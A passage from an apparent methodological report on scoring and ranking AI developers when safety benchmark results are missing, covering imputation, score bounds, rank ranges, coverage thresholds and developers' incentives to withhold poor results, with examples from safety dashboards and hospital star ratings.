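where $E$ stands for the average over models with the same $z$. If scores are missing at random, $\delta$ is zero and the reported scores are a fair guide. If developers hide bad results, $\delta$ is not zero, and the table can't reveal its size. That would take models whose scores were missing and known at the same time.

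Suppose models with similar scores on every other test have jailbreak resistance scores spread evenly between 20 and 80, where higher is safer. Developers publish only the scores above 50. The published scores average 65 and the hidden ones average 35, so $\delta$ is −30. The test average, regression and EM would all fill the gaps with about 65. Nearest neighbors would fill them with published scores, which are all above 50. Multiple imputation would add a margin of error, but its draws would still center on 65, about 30 points too high.

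Domínguez-Torreiro is more optimistic. In his slides, he describes multiple imputation as often unbiased when data are missing not at random, and says that EM might be too. This can be nearly true when the other indicators predict the missing one very well. If a country's education and employment figures almost determine its income, for example, leaving out the income figure conceals very little. But this reassurance is weakest for the kind of data an AI safety index uses, because many pairs of safety tests have correlations below 0.6, and a single predictor with a correlation of 0.6 leaves 64% of the variation unexplained.

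Accuracy tests don't help either, because they hide and then estimate scores that somebody had already reported. The MatrixFormer paper acknowledges this about its own evaluation, since naturally missing entries have no true value to compare with. The 15.6-point error in the table above has the same limitation. *How to rank imputation methods?* (Näf, Grzesiak and Scornet, 2025) offers a way to choose between methods without the complete data, but it concerns data missing at random.

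The builder therefore needs another source for $\delta$, and the best one is new testing. If ten developers withhold a jailbreak score, an evaluator could pick four of the models at random and run the test. If those four average 35 instead of the filled-in 65, the builder has reason to lower the other six estimates by 30 points, though a correction based on four models is rough.

A score from an earlier version of the same model is easier to obtain. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 87.20 on red teaming in the previous edition. Carrying that score over would give Alibaba 61.47 overall and seventh place, assuming its newer model resists attacks no better than the old one did. If neither kind of evidence exists, the index builder can only choose a penalty and print it next to the estimate.

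## Showing how far a ranking could move

Renormalization, worst-case scoring and imputation each assign one value to a missing score. An index builder who can't defend any single value can instead publish the whole range of possible values, along with every rank the model could hold.

### Bounds on a score

On a scale from 0 to 100 where higher is safer, the lower bound is the worst-case score $L$, with every gap counted as 0. The upper bound $U$ counts every gap as 100:

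$$U = L + 100\,W .$$

The full score must lie between these two bounds, whatever the reason for the missing results. The distance between the bounds depends only on the missing weight $W$, so a model missing results for a quarter of the index's weight has a range of 25 points. Without its jailbreak result, model A could score anywhere from 71 to 96.

The economist Charles Manski began the formal study of such bounds in 1989, and it has since grown into a field called partial identification. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, explains the basic case with a survey that some people don't answer. Let $y$ be a person's income, $d$ any amount of money, and $z$ equal 1 for people who answered and 0 for the rest. Then

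$$P(y \le d \mid z=1)\,P(z=1) \;\le\; P(y \le d) \;\le\; P(y \le d \mid z=1)\,P(z=1) + P(z=0) .$$

If 80% of people answer an income survey and half of those earn less than $50,000, then between 40% and 60% of everyone surveyed earns less than that. The width of the range is the share of people who didn't answer. Economists call these "worst case bounds", as in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020). The term is confusing here because one end of the range is the best case.

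Manski separates this kind of uncertainty from sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows. Asking Alibaba's model another thousand MASK questions would make its honesty score more precise, but only a red-teaming result would narrow its overall range much.

### From score bounds to rank ranges

One model certainly ranks above another if its lower bound is higher than the other's upper bound. Model A's range of 71 to 96 is above model C's score of 65, so A ranks above C whatever the missing result is. Model B's score of 73 falls inside A's range, so the order of A and B depends on the missing result.

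For a single gap of weight $w$, the builder can also calculate the break-even score at which the order changes:

$$x^{*} = \frac{S_B - L_A}{w} = \frac{73 - 71}{0.25} = 8 .$$

Model A stays ahead unless more than 92% of jailbreaks succeed against it. This threshold is often more useful to a reader than the range, because it shows what result on one test would change the ranking.

A model's rank range follows from comparing its bounds with everyone else's:

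$$\text{best rank}_i = 1 + \#\{k : L_k > U_i\}, \qquad \text{worst rank}_i = 1 + \#\{k \ne i : U_k > L_i\} .$$

A model's best possible rank depends only on how many models are certain to beat it, and its worst possible rank depends on how many could. In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) count in much the same way for noisy results, using a statistical test to decide which models are clearly better or worse. Their ranges cover random error and variation between tasks, but not missing tests.

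### Alibaba's possible places

On the Center for AI Safety dashboard, lower scores are safer, so the best case for Alibaba's missing red-teaming score is 0 and the worst is 100. Alibaba's overall score could therefore be anywhere from 46.93 to 63.60, and its rank anywhere from third to seventh.

| Alibaba's red-teaming score | Alibaba's rank | Companies with a measured score in this band |
|---|---|---|
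| Below about 1 | 3 | None |
| About 1 to 45 | 4 | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| About 45 to 64.5 | 5 | None |
| 64.5 to about 80 | 6 | Google DeepMind, Z.ai |
| Above about 80 | 7 | xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral |

Alibaba could rank third only if attackers almost never defeated its model, but the best measured score is 41.5. An index builder might reasonably limit the missing score to the range that other companies obtained, from 41.5 to 90.91. Alibaba's overall score would then lie between 53.85 and 62.09, and its rank between fourth and seventh.

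Alibaba could still place fifth, as printed, but only with a red-teaming score in a range that contains none of the seven measured scores. If its score matched any of those seven, it would rank fourth, sixth or seventh. Readers can't see this from the printed table.

### Meta's missing benchmarks

Meta received a D- in the current harms domain of the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, where it has no result on four of the nine indicators. The bounds remove most of the doubt that these missing results cast on its fourth place overall.

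The reviewers chose their own weights within each domain, so nobody can calculate how much the four missing benchmarks should count. A builder can get around this by replacing the entire domain grade, which covers any weights the reviewers might have used. The Future of Life Institute counts a D- as 0.7, an F as 0 and an A+ as 4.3, and each domain makes up a sixth of the overall score. If $g$ is the new grade, Meta's overall score becomes

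$$1.32 + \frac{g - 0.7}{6} ,$$

which runs from about 1.20 to about 1.92. Google DeepMind is above that range with 2.01 and Z.ai is below it with 0.88, so Meta stays fourth. Even this range is generous, since the highest grade anyone received in the domain was Anthropic's B-, which would put Meta at about 1.65.

The calculation is approximate because the institute publishes only letter grades for the domains. The average behind Meta's D- could be closer to 1.0, which would lower both ends of the range by about 0.05 but leave Meta fourth. The calculation also assumes the other companies' scores are correct. Google DeepMind has an unverified zero in the same domain, but the two companies could change places only if Google DeepMind's domain average fell by about half a grade point and Meta's rose to an A+.

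Z.ai and Alibaba, by contrast, have overall scores of 0.88 and 0.87, so a difference of 0.06 in one domain could reverse their order. If five reviewers graded a domain and one changed a D to a D+, the overall score would move by 0.01. Alibaba's missing red-teaming result is one of six tests within one of nine indicators within one of six domains. With equal weights at every level, that result could still change Alibaba's overall score by up to 0.013 of a grade point, which is more than the difference between the companies. The index could list them as tied for fifth without losing anything.

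### The AI Pluralism Index

An index can routinely publish its bounds. *Measuring What Matters* (Mushkani, 2025) proposes the AI Pluralism Index, which scores how much the people affected by AI systems can influence them. The index has four equally weighted dimensions: participatory governance, inclusivity and diversity, transparency, and accountability. Each indicator has a value between 0 and 1, or "Unknown" if the evidence is missing.

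Suppose a dimension has $n$ indicators, of which $k$ are known, with values $s_j$. Coverage is $C = k/n$, and the dimension gets three scores:

$$S_{\text{evidence}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{known}} s_j , \qquad S_{\text{known}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{\text{known}} s_j , \qquad S_{\text{optimistic}} = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\sum_{\text{known}} s_j + n - k\Big) .$$

The evidence score counts unknowns as zero, the known-only score leaves them out and renormalizes, and the optimistic score counts them as one. Each overall score is the average of the four dimension scores. Within a dimension, the evidence score equals $C$ times the known-only score, and the optimistic score equals the evidence score plus $1 - C$.

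Mushkani recommends the evidence score for purchasing and safety-critical uses, where unproven safeguards should get no credit. For research, he recommends the known-only score with the full range and the coverage of each dimension.

In the pilot, which used evidence up to September 2025, OpenAI had the highest known-only score, 0.32, with coverage of about 40%. Anthropic was second, with a score of 0.20 and coverage of 28%. Stability AI, Mistral and Google DeepMind scored between 0.15 and 0.17. Six other organizations, including Meta and Alibaba Cloud, scored about 0.14, and the Vietnamese developer VinAI scored 0.12. Median coverage was about 18%.

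The paper's chart of results shows the known-only scores, with coverage in a column beside them. The other two scores can be estimated by assuming that each organization's coverage is the same in every dimension:

| | Coverage | Unknown as zero | Known only | Unknown as one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 40% | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic | 28% | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| An organization scoring 0.14 with median coverage | 18% | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.85 |

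These ranges overlap almost completely. OpenAI leads in the first two score columns but comes last of the three if every unknown counts as one, because it has the fewest unknowns. The chart's order therefore reflects what the index could document, and with so little coverage it may be better not to rank some organizations.

The known-only score is usually off-center in its range, although Mushkani calls it a midpoint. With equal coverage across dimensions, a known-only score of 0.32 sits 32% of the way up its range. When the score is low, most of the range lies above it.

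What counts as unknown is also somewhat ambiguous. The scoring guide for graded indicators gives a 0 when there is "no verifiable artifact", meaning no public document that proves the practice. One coder could record a missing document as a known zero and another as unknown. Recording a known zero lowers the known-only score and raises coverage, so a range is only as reliable as the rule for telling these cases apart.

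Mushkani plans to show how scores vary with coverage and to report where ranks flip. An AI safety index could do the same with little extra work, since the break-even calculation already identifies the flips.

### Narrowing the range with assumptions

Under Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility", conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them become stronger. The assumption that Alibaba's missing score falls within the range of measured values was mild, and it ruled out only third place. The builder could also assume that the new model's red-teaming score is within 10 points of its predecessor's 87.20. With the measured maximum of 90.91 still as the upper limit, the red-teaming score would be between 77.20 and 90.91 and the overall score between 59.80 and 62.09, which would put Alibaba in sixth or seventh place.

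This works by keeping only the values that satisfy every assumption. In Manski's example, the records of three clinicians put patients' survival rate at 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.5 to 1. If the true rate is the same for all three groups, it must be between 0.5 and 0.6. But if the groups differ, this narrower range may be wrong for all of them. Likewise, sixth or seventh place is credible only to readers who accept that Alibaba's new model resists attacks about as well as the old one.

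Multiple imputation also assigns a probability to each rank. When the missing score is drawn from a normal distribution based on the regression on exam miscalibration (mean 85, standard deviation 17), Alibaba comes seventh in about 62% of draws, sixth in 26%, fifth in 10% and fourth in 1%. A 90% interval would run from fifth to seventh.

These percentages depend heavily on how the builder fills in the missing score. If the builder instead picks one of the seven measured scores at random, Alibaba comes fourth in 2 of 7 cases, sixth in 2 and seventh in 3. Switching from one defensible method to the other raises the chance of fourth place from 1% to 29%. Neither method allows for a developer that hides bad results, but the full range from third to seventh does.

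### Changing the weights as well

A rank could move for reasons other than gaps. In an uncertainty analysis, the builder recalculates the index under different reasonable choices and records how far the ranks shift. The builder can use a sensitivity analysis to find which choice caused the shift. The OECD handbook covers both analyses in the same step.

A simple version for the dashboard doubles the weight of one test at a time while letting Alibaba's missing score take any value from 0 to 100.

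| Company | Printed rank | Range from the gap alone | Range from the gap and the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 2–3 |
| xAI | 3 | 3–4 | 2–4 |
| Z.ai | 4 | 4–5 | 4–5 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 5 | 3–7 | 2–7 |
| Google DeepMind | 6 | 5–6 | 5–7 |
| DeepSeek | 7 | 6–7 | 5–7 |
| Mistral | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Anthropic ranks first and Mistral ranks last in every combination. Alibaba's rank depends much more on the gap than on the weights. OpenAI's rank barely depends on the gap, but the company falls behind xAI when the virology test counts double.

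Two companies' rank ranges can overlap even when their order is certain. xAI and Z.ai could each be fourth, but xAI is ahead in every case. Both have complete results, and a good score for Alibaba would lower both their ranks. A builder should list the pairs whose order is uncertain. Considering the gap alone, these are Alibaba paired with each of xAI, Z.ai, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek.

Established indices undergo larger versions of this exercise. Auditors of the Global Innovation Index, published by the United Nations agency for intellectual property (WIPO, 2025), varied the estimates for missing data, the weights and the formula for combining scores. All the published ranks fell within the resulting 90% intervals. This is reassuring about the choice of method, but a rank can fall within a very wide interval, so an index should report the width too.

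Random error in the measured scores can also move a ranking. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) repeatedly ranked 173 models on random sets of 268 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark with 500 tasks. The two tied leaders each came first only about 30% of the time, and their 80% intervals both ran from first to sixth place. Thirteen models were in the top tier, a group whose rank intervals all share at least one position. That rule suits random error, but applying it to the dashboard's gap would put xAI and Z.ai in one tier even though their order is settled.

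Ordinary resampling can also give ranges that are too narrow when models are tied. In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations with ties, these ranges contained the true ranks about 66% of the time, compared with 98% for their counting method. Xu and colleagues draw fewer tasks than the benchmark contains, partly to address this.

### Whether the ranges are too wide to use

The complaint that bounds are too wide is decades old. The statisticians William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey suggested a similar worst-case treatment of unanswered surveys in 1954, but by 1977, as Manski recounts, Cochran had concluded that the resulting values were too large to be useful. Manski replies that a wide range accurately reflects what the data can support, and that researchers who want a narrower one should collect better data or defend a stronger assumption.

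The examples here support both sides to some extent. In the AI Pluralism Index, the ranges are too wide to order the organizations. That is a good reason to distrust the printed order, but it doesn't help a buyer much. For Meta, even the widest possible range settled the question. Bounds can also be narrower than people expect. *Bounding MrP* (2026) puts bounds on estimates of regional public opinion when detailed census data are missing, and they were narrow for both Swiss referendums and American opinion on same-sex marriage.

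A reader choosing a model may also misread "3–7" as fifth because five is the middle number. But the range doesn't show which rank is most likely, and none of the seven measured red-teaming scores would put Alibaba fifth. Whether people choose better with ranges than with single ranks is an empirical question that can't be settled by the statistical case for bounds.

If an index has to print one number, there is a modest case for using the middle of the score range. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Accounting for Nonresponse in Election Polls*, show that a midpoint estimate minimizes a poll's total margin of error, including error from nonresponse. The gap can make Alibaba's midpoint of 55.27 wrong by at most about 8.3 points, but it can make the printed 56.32 wrong by as much as 9.4. The midpoint limits the largest possible error, but it isn't the most probable score.

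Few visitors to Leapfrog's hospital pages opened its methodology document, so the range should appear in the ranking itself. Alibaba's row could read "56.32 on five of six tests; possible score 46.93–63.60; possible rank 3–7". A note could add that the company keeps fifth place only if its red-teaming score is between about 45 and 64.5.

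## Deciding when too much is missing to rank

The score ranges in the AI Pluralism Index overlap almost completely because the typical organization has evidence for less than a fifth of the index. With gaps that large, an index builder can decline to give a rank. A coverage threshold makes this a rule for everyone by setting the minimum coverage a model or developer needs to be ranked.

### Rules of thumb from country indices

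Most of the practical advice comes from people who compare countries. Domínguez-Torreiro gives three rules of thumb:

- Each country should have valid data for at least 65–75% of the indicators.
- Each indicator should have valid data for at least half of the countries. Otherwise the builder should drop it and look for an alternative.
- Imputation is often unreliable if more than 40% of the values in the data set are missing.

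He applies the first rule within each dimension as well as overall. On the Center for AI Safety dashboard, Alibaba Cloud has results for five of the six equally weighted tests, so its overall coverage is 83%. But if a builder grouped Agent Red Teaming and the virology test into a dimension for resistance to misuse, Alibaba would have results for only half of that dimension and would fail the rule. Similarly, in the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, if the four benchmarks are Meta's only gaps, it has 33 of 37 indicators (89%) but only five of the nine under current harms (56%).

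These percentages are conventions and vary somewhat. *Step 3* (Damioli, 2018), another set of Joint Research Centre training slides from a year earlier, put the minimum at 65% for both countries and indicators. Damioli adds that thresholds should reflect how important an indicator is, and that an index can tolerate more missing values if its indicators correlate well.

The second point explains why the work behind the Epoch Capabilities Index was possible with 81% of its scores missing, about twice the 40% limit. Safety benchmarks correlate less strongly than capability benchmarks, which is a reason to allow fewer missing scores in a safety index than the rules of thumb do.

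An indicator's importance matters most when applying the rule about dropping indicators. In the AI Agent Index, most agents have no published internal safety results and no data from third-party testing. An index builder who followed the rule would drop both indicators and score the agents on what their developers were more willing to disclose. It would be better to keep such indicators in a separate column outside the score, or to accept that most agents can't be ranked.

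Sometimes too much is missing to rank any model. In Stanford HAI's nearly empty table of safety benchmarks, no model comes close to 65% coverage, and no benchmark has results for half of the models. A ranking based on that table would mostly reflect which results each developer reported, so leaving the ranking empty seems right.

### The Global Innovation Index

The Global Innovation Index has for years used a fixed rule for how much data an economy needs to be included. WIPO's *Conceptual and measurement framework of the Global Innovation Index* (2025) gives the rule for the 2025 edition, which had 53 indicators for inputs, such as education and infrastructure, and 25 for outputs, such as patents. An economy needed data for about two thirds of the indicators in each group. It also needed scores for at least two of the three sub-pillars in each of the index's seven dimensions, called pillars.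 The latest edition, WIPO's *Global Innovation Index 2026* (2026), covers 139 economies, as the previous one did.

The rule excluded 110 economies. Among the 139 that qualified, 11.2% of the values were missing, and WIPO left those values out of the averages instead of estimating them. The threshold therefore limits how much of a score can come from renormalization.

The separate requirement for outputs catches gaps that a rule for the whole index could miss. An economy with every input indicator and no output indicators would have 53 of 78 values, or 68%, and would pass a two-thirds rule applied to the whole index, even though outputs make up half of the final score. It's therefore better to measure coverage by weight than by number of indicators. According to the *Joint Research Centre (JRC) statistical audit of the 2025 Global Innovation Index* (Lagüera González, Ravanos and colleagues,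 2025), the current criteria date from 2016, after missing values had made the output scores of several economies too unstable in earlier editions.

Even this well-documented rule is stated inconsistently. WIPO gives the minimum for outputs as 15 indicators, while the auditors give it as 17 of 25. Two thirds of 25 is 16.7, which rounds up to 17. WIPO exempts one output indicator from the requirement, but 15 of the remaining 24 is 62.5%, which is still short of two thirds. An economy with 16 output indicators would meet WIPO's minimum but not the auditors'. An AI index can avoid this by printing the threshold as a count or a weight and listing the indicators it applies to.

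The auditors also point to two indicators with data for only 47% and 45% of the economies, below the minimum in the Joint Research Centre's rule of thumb, but WIPO kept both.

WIPO compiles a report on the economies outside its ranking that lists which indicators are missing or out of date, and supplies it on request. An AI index could easily do the same for developers that fall short of its threshold, so that they could find out which tests they still need.

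### What a threshold guarantees

Suppose a model has 80% coverage and averages 90 out of 100 on the tests it has taken. Its renormalized score is then 90. This could be too high by up to $0.2 \times 90 = 18$ points, if it would have scored 0 on the missing tests, or too low by up to $0.2 \times 10 = 2$ points, if it would have scored 100, according to the error formula for renormalization. The full score is between 72 and 92, so almost all of the possible range is below the renormalized score.

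A threshold limits this error without making the order certain. Take two models that both have coverage $c$ and whose reported averages are $R_1$ and $R_2$. The first is certain to be ahead only if its worst case beats the other's best case:

$$c\,R_1 > c\,R_2 + 100(1-c), \qquad \text{or} \qquad R_1 - R_2 > \frac{100(1-c)}{c} .$$

| Coverage of both models | Most that a reported average of 90 can be too high | Lead that guarantees the order |
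|---|---|---|
| 67% | 30 points | 50 points |
| 75% | 22.5 | 33.3 |
| 80% | 18 | 25 |
| 90% | 9 | 11.1 |
| 95% | 4.5 | 5.3 |

At a threshold of two thirds, which the Global Innovation Index uses, a model would need a 50-point lead to guarantee the order. Real leads are rarely close to that. Missing results are usually less extreme than 0 or 100, so most orders will hold with much smaller leads. But a builder who wants the ranking to be right even in bad cases needs a threshold of 90% or more.

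It's also possible to work backwards from an acceptable error. Let $e$ be the largest error the builder will accept, and $D$ the largest plausible difference between a model's average on the reported tests and its average on the missing ones. The minimum coverage is then

$$c_{\min} = 1 - \frac{e}{D} .$$

The threshold depends heavily on the choice of $D$. Among the seven companies with complete dashboard results, a company's score on one test differs from its average on the other five by a mean of about 23 points. If the builder accepts an error of 5 points, setting $D$ to 23 gives a threshold of 78%, so five of the six tests are enough. The largest difference is about 60 points, for Mistral, which scored 19.5 on TextQuests Harm and averaged 79.2 on the rest. Setting $D$ to 60 raises the threshold to 92%, so a company needs all six.

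On an index of six tests, each test changes coverage by about 17 percentage points. The choice of threshold within the Joint Research Centre's range of 65–75% can therefore determine whether a company is ranked. A company with results for four of the six tests has 67% coverage, so it passes at a threshold of 65% and fails at 70%.

A threshold also doesn't account for which results are missing. Alibaba qualifies at any threshold up to 83%, yet its published fifth place depends on having no score for one of the harder tests. A company that passes the threshold therefore still needs a rank range.

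If developers choose what to publish, a threshold also gives them a reason to report just enough to pass. Suppose an index has ten equally weighted tests and ranks only models with published results on at least 70% of them. A model that averages 85 on seven tests and 35 on the other three has a full score of 70. If its developer publishes only the seven good results, the model qualifies and renormalization raises its score to 85. A developer that expects to come last can publish fewer than seven results to avoid being ranked.

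### Compulsory dimensions

An overall threshold treats all missing weight alike, but having no calibration result is different from never having been tested for jailbreaks. An index builder can make a dimension compulsory, so that a model without results in it gets no rank, however complete its other results are.

The US government's hospital ratings have a rule of this type. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, gives hospitals one to five stars. According to CMS's *Overall Hospital Quality Star Ratings* (2026), the measures fall into five groups: mortality, safety of care, readmission, patient experience, and timely and effective care. To get a rating, a hospital needs at least three measures in each of at least three groups, including mortality or safety of care. In 2026, 3,203 hospitals qualified and 1,366 didn't. When a hospital has no score for a group,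 CMS spreads that group's weight over the others, which is renormalization applied to whole dimensions.

A hospital can qualify for a rating with the mortality group instead of the safety group. Of the 3,203 rated hospitals, 844 (26%) have fewer than three safety measures. Someone comparing overall stars would not know that about a quarter of the ratings contain little or no evidence on safety.

CMS partly allows for this by comparing each hospital with others in its peer group. It assigns peer groups by whether a hospital has enough measures in three, four or five measure groups. An AI index could also rank models only against others with similar coverage, though it would need far more than eight companies.

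CMS has also started to limit how far good results elsewhere can make up for poor safety. Before 2026, a hospital in the worst quarter for safety could still get five stars. Now it can get no more than four if it has at least three safety measures. The cap affected 15 hospitals in 2026. CMS (2025) announced both the cap and a stronger rule in November 2025. From 2027, hospitals in the worst quarter are due to lose one star, though TechTarget notes that those already on one star are exempt. Mondaq's *CMS updates pay price rules and adds new quality steps for 2026* reports the agency's estimates, based on 2024 data, that the cap would have affected 14 of 2,847 hospitals and the one-star reduction 459.

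Both limits have the same loophole. A hospital with three poor safety results can lose a star, but one with two can't. This may be tolerable for hospitals, which generally can't choose which measures CMS collects and often lack a score because they treated too few patients for it to be reliable. Among hospitals with enough measures in all five groups, 78% have at least 100 beds, compared with 7% of those with enough in only four.

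AI developers often do have a choice, so an AI index that copied the rule would give them a reason to stop at two safety tests. The index could remove that incentive by applying the cap to missing results as well as bad ones. For example, a model without a red-teaming result couldn't rank in the top three. Unlike worst-case scoring, this doesn't invent a score for the missing test. The index would still have to explain the cap next to the model's name, or readers would mistake the cap for a finding about the model.

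If the dashboard required an Agent Red Teaming result for ranking, Alibaba would be unranked and the other seven companies would keep their printed order. This seems better than the common-test comparison, which kept Alibaba by dropping everyone else's red-teaming results. Alibaba's five scores could still appear below the ranking, in a row marked "not ranked: no red-teaming result".

The drawback is that coverage can change for reasons unrelated to the organization being rated. In 2026, 89 hospitals qualified for a star rating because CMS had added a new mortality measure, which gave them the third one they needed. Another 12 lost their rating because CMS had retired two other measures. An AI index that required a result from HELM Safety's frozen leaderboard would exclude every new model. A builder could instead require a result from any of several jailbreak tests, but then some models would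 qualify with an easier test than others. I would be cautious about this only where the tests' scores also enter the average, because an easier test is still much better than none as a condition for entry.

### What to publish about coverage

Readers can't judge a threshold unless they can see how each model passed it. A coverage statement is a short record that goes with each row of the ranking. It should give the share of the index's weight that has actual values, overall and by dimension, and a reason code for every gap. It also needs the date, the exact model version and the name of whoever ran each test. For Alibaba's row on the dashboard, with the invented misuse dimension from above, it could look like this:

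| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Weight covered | 83% (five of six tests) |
| Coverage by dimension | Resistance to misuse 50%, other tests 100% |
| Gaps | Agent Red Teaming: never run or run failed, reason unknown |
| Date | Results accessed May 15, 2026 |
| Model version | Qwen3.6-Max, preview version |
| Who ran the tests | Center for AI Safety |

The date matters because someone may have run the missing test since then. If a company's results come from several models, as xAI's do in the AI Safety Index, the statement should give the model version used for each test.

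*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) shows how seldom this information is available. It describes a system that combines benchmark descriptions, test-run records and model information, covering 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so nobody could check it against another party's. Where several organizations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in about half of the cases, which is a good reason to say who ran each test.

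The system also has to work out which results belong to the same model, because sources use different names for it, such as "gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613". Failing to match two names for one model would create a false gap in the table, while merging two different versions would hide a real one.

Evaluation Cards include a completeness score, which measures how many of 28 documentation fields are filled in for a benchmark. The median benchmark scores 10.7%, or three fields. This is different from coverage, which is the share of an index's tests that a model has results for. A model can have full coverage even if every test in the index is that badly documented, and fully documenting a benchmark doesn't increase the coverage of a model that has never taken it. A builder can use completeness to help choose which indicators to include, and coverage to help decide which models to rank.

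## How each scoring rule changes what developers report

A developer that knows how an index treats missing results can choose which results to leave out, so the scoring rule affects where the gaps in a table appear. The methods described so far take those gaps as given.

### What a developer can gain by choosing

Suppose a model has ten independent test scores, each equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, where higher is safer. Its expected average is 50. On average, the ten scores split the scale into eleven equal parts, so the $k$-th lowest has an expected value of $100k/11$. A developer that publishes only the best five can therefore expect them to average

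$$\frac{100}{11} \times \frac{6+7+8+9+10}{5} \approx 72.7 .$$

The best three of a developer's ten scores have an expected average of 81.8, and the single best score has an expected value of 90.9. If the developer published all ten, their average would reach 81.8 less than 1% of the time.

How much a developer gains by withholding results depends on how uneven the model's scores are. If a model scores 50 on every test, the developer gains nothing by hiding any of them, but hiding one terrible score among several excellent ones helps a lot. An index that rewards selective reporting therefore favors models with severe weaknesses over models with consistent scores.

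Developers can't choose which of their scores appear on the Center for AI Safety's dashboard, but the scores illustrate how much selective reporting could change a ranking. If Mistral could publish only its best three results while every other company published everything, its average would improve from 69.27 to 48.07 (lower is safer), and it would rise from last place to fourth. If it published only its TextQuests Harm score of 19.50, it would rank first. Any of the eight companies could rank first by publishing only its best result, because each has at least one score better than Anthropic's leading average of 34.80.

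### The best reply to each rule

Most rules for gaps put some value $v_j$ in place of a missing score $x_j$, even if nobody prints it. In a weighted average where higher is safer, withholding the score changes the developer's total by

$$w_j\,(v_j - x_j) ,$$

so withholding pays whenever the replacement is better than the real result.

| Rule | What replaces the missing score | What a developer gains by withholding |
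|---|---|---|
| Renormalization | Its own average on the results it publishes | Anything below that average |
| Test average | The other developers' published average on that test | Anything below the field's average |
| Estimate from other tests | The score that its other results predict | Anything worse than predicted |
| Common-test comparison | Nothing, since the test drops out for everyone | Tests on which it does unusually badly against its rivals |
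| Worst-case scoring | 0 | Nothing |

Under renormalization, each omission gives the developer a reason to make another. Without its jailbreak score, model A averages 94.7 on its other results of 98, 95 and 91. The 91 is now below average, so dropping it raises the average to 96.5. Dropping the 95 next raises it to 98, the only score left. A coverage threshold stops these omissions earlier, at the smallest number of results that still qualifies the model for a rank.

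Filling gaps with the test average causes a similar spiral across companies. Lower scores are better on Agent Red Teaming, and the seven companies with scores average 71.67. If each could choose whether to publish, xAI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral would withhold because their scores are worse than that average. Google DeepMind (68.00) would then withhold too, because the remaining two companies, Anthropic (44.50) and OpenAI (41.50), average 43.00. Anthropic would withhold next, because OpenAI's score is better than its own. Only OpenAI would still publish, and every other company would be credited with 41.50, so the test would no longer distinguish between them.

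More elaborate estimates don't remove the problem. If an index filled gaps with the test average plus a company's own margin, xAI could improve its overall score by about 5.5 points by hiding its red-teaming result, which is much worse than that method predicts. When the prediction method is good, developers gain most by hiding unexpectedly bad results, which are the ones safety tests are meant to find.

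In a common-test comparison, one developer can remove a test from everyone's score, so xAI could pass OpenAI by withholding its red-teaming result.

Worst-case scoring is the only rule in the table under which publishing a result never lowers a developer's score. A developer who hides a result loses points unless that result is exactly 0.

### Rules that leave nothing to gain

Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data*, give a general condition for removing the incentive. Let $x$ be a full set of results and $x'$ any set that someone could produce from it by leaving some out. The rule $f$ must satisfy

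$$f(x) \ge f(x') .$$

They call such a rule truthful. In their example, a college accepts two admissions tests, the SAT and the ACT. If it admits people who report only a high ACT score, it must also admit people with a high ACT score and a low SAT score, because they could leave out the SAT. Under such a rule, an AI index can't rank a model with nine good results above one with the same nine and a bad tenth. That will seem unfair to a developer that never ran the tenth test, but the index's builder can't give it the benefit of the doubt without also giving it to developers that are hiding a bad result.

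The researchers tested this on credit applications from four countries. They deleted a fifth of the data at random to simulate information that applicants hadn't withheld on purpose, and balanced the data so that guessing would be right about half the time. They compared ordinary classifiers, which predict whether to approve an applicant, with truthful ones. The ordinary classifier below replaces missing numbers with the average and missing categories with the most common answer. The truthful one combines several classifiers that each require a fixed set of information, and gives each applicant the most favorable decision from the classifiers for which they have all the required information.

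| Data set | Average filling, everyone honest | Average filling, applicants withhold | Truthful method, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 80.2% | 70.1% | 79.5% |
| Germany | 66.3% | 52.3% | 62.5% |
| Poland | 72.9% | 50.7% | 67.8% |
| Taiwan | 65.7% | 50.1% | 64.8% |

Once applicants could withhold information, filling in missing values with averages was little better than guessing in three of the four countries. The truthful method was 0.7 to 5.1 percentage points less accurate when everyone was honest, but withholding didn't affect its accuracy.

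Average filling sometimes holds up even when applicants withhold information. With only four pieces of information per applicant, it did about as well as the truthful method on the Australian and Polish data. The filled-in values happened to count against applicants there, so hiding information rarely helped. The incentive to withhold depends on how favorable the filled-in value is.

Another truthful method from Krishnaswamy and colleagues uses only weights of zero or more and counts a missing value as zero, as worst-case scoring does, and it has the same drawback. They acknowledge that their methods may hurt people who have more missing data for innocent reasons, and consider this partly unavoidable.

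### Why silence might unravel

A builder could instead leave the gaps blank and let readers judge them. In 1981, economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that sellers in a similar situation would disclose almost everything, even without a penalty for silence.

Suppose every developer has a jailbreak-resistance score, the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and readers know this. If everyone stays silent, readers assume each developer has the average score, 50. Developers with scores above 50 therefore gain by publishing. Readers then infer that the silent developers are all below 50, and assume 25 for them. Now everyone above 25 publishes, and readers assume 12.5 for the rest. This process, which economists call unraveling, continues until only the developer with the lowest score has nothing to gain from publishing.

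Skeptical readers create the opposite incentive to the one in the red-teaming example. There, test-average filling gave developers that withheld a result the average score of those that published. That average rose each time a weak developer stopped publishing, which made withholding more attractive. Skeptical readers instead assign a developer that withholds its result the average they expect among all those withholding. That average falls each time a strong developer publishes, which gives the rest more reason to publish too.

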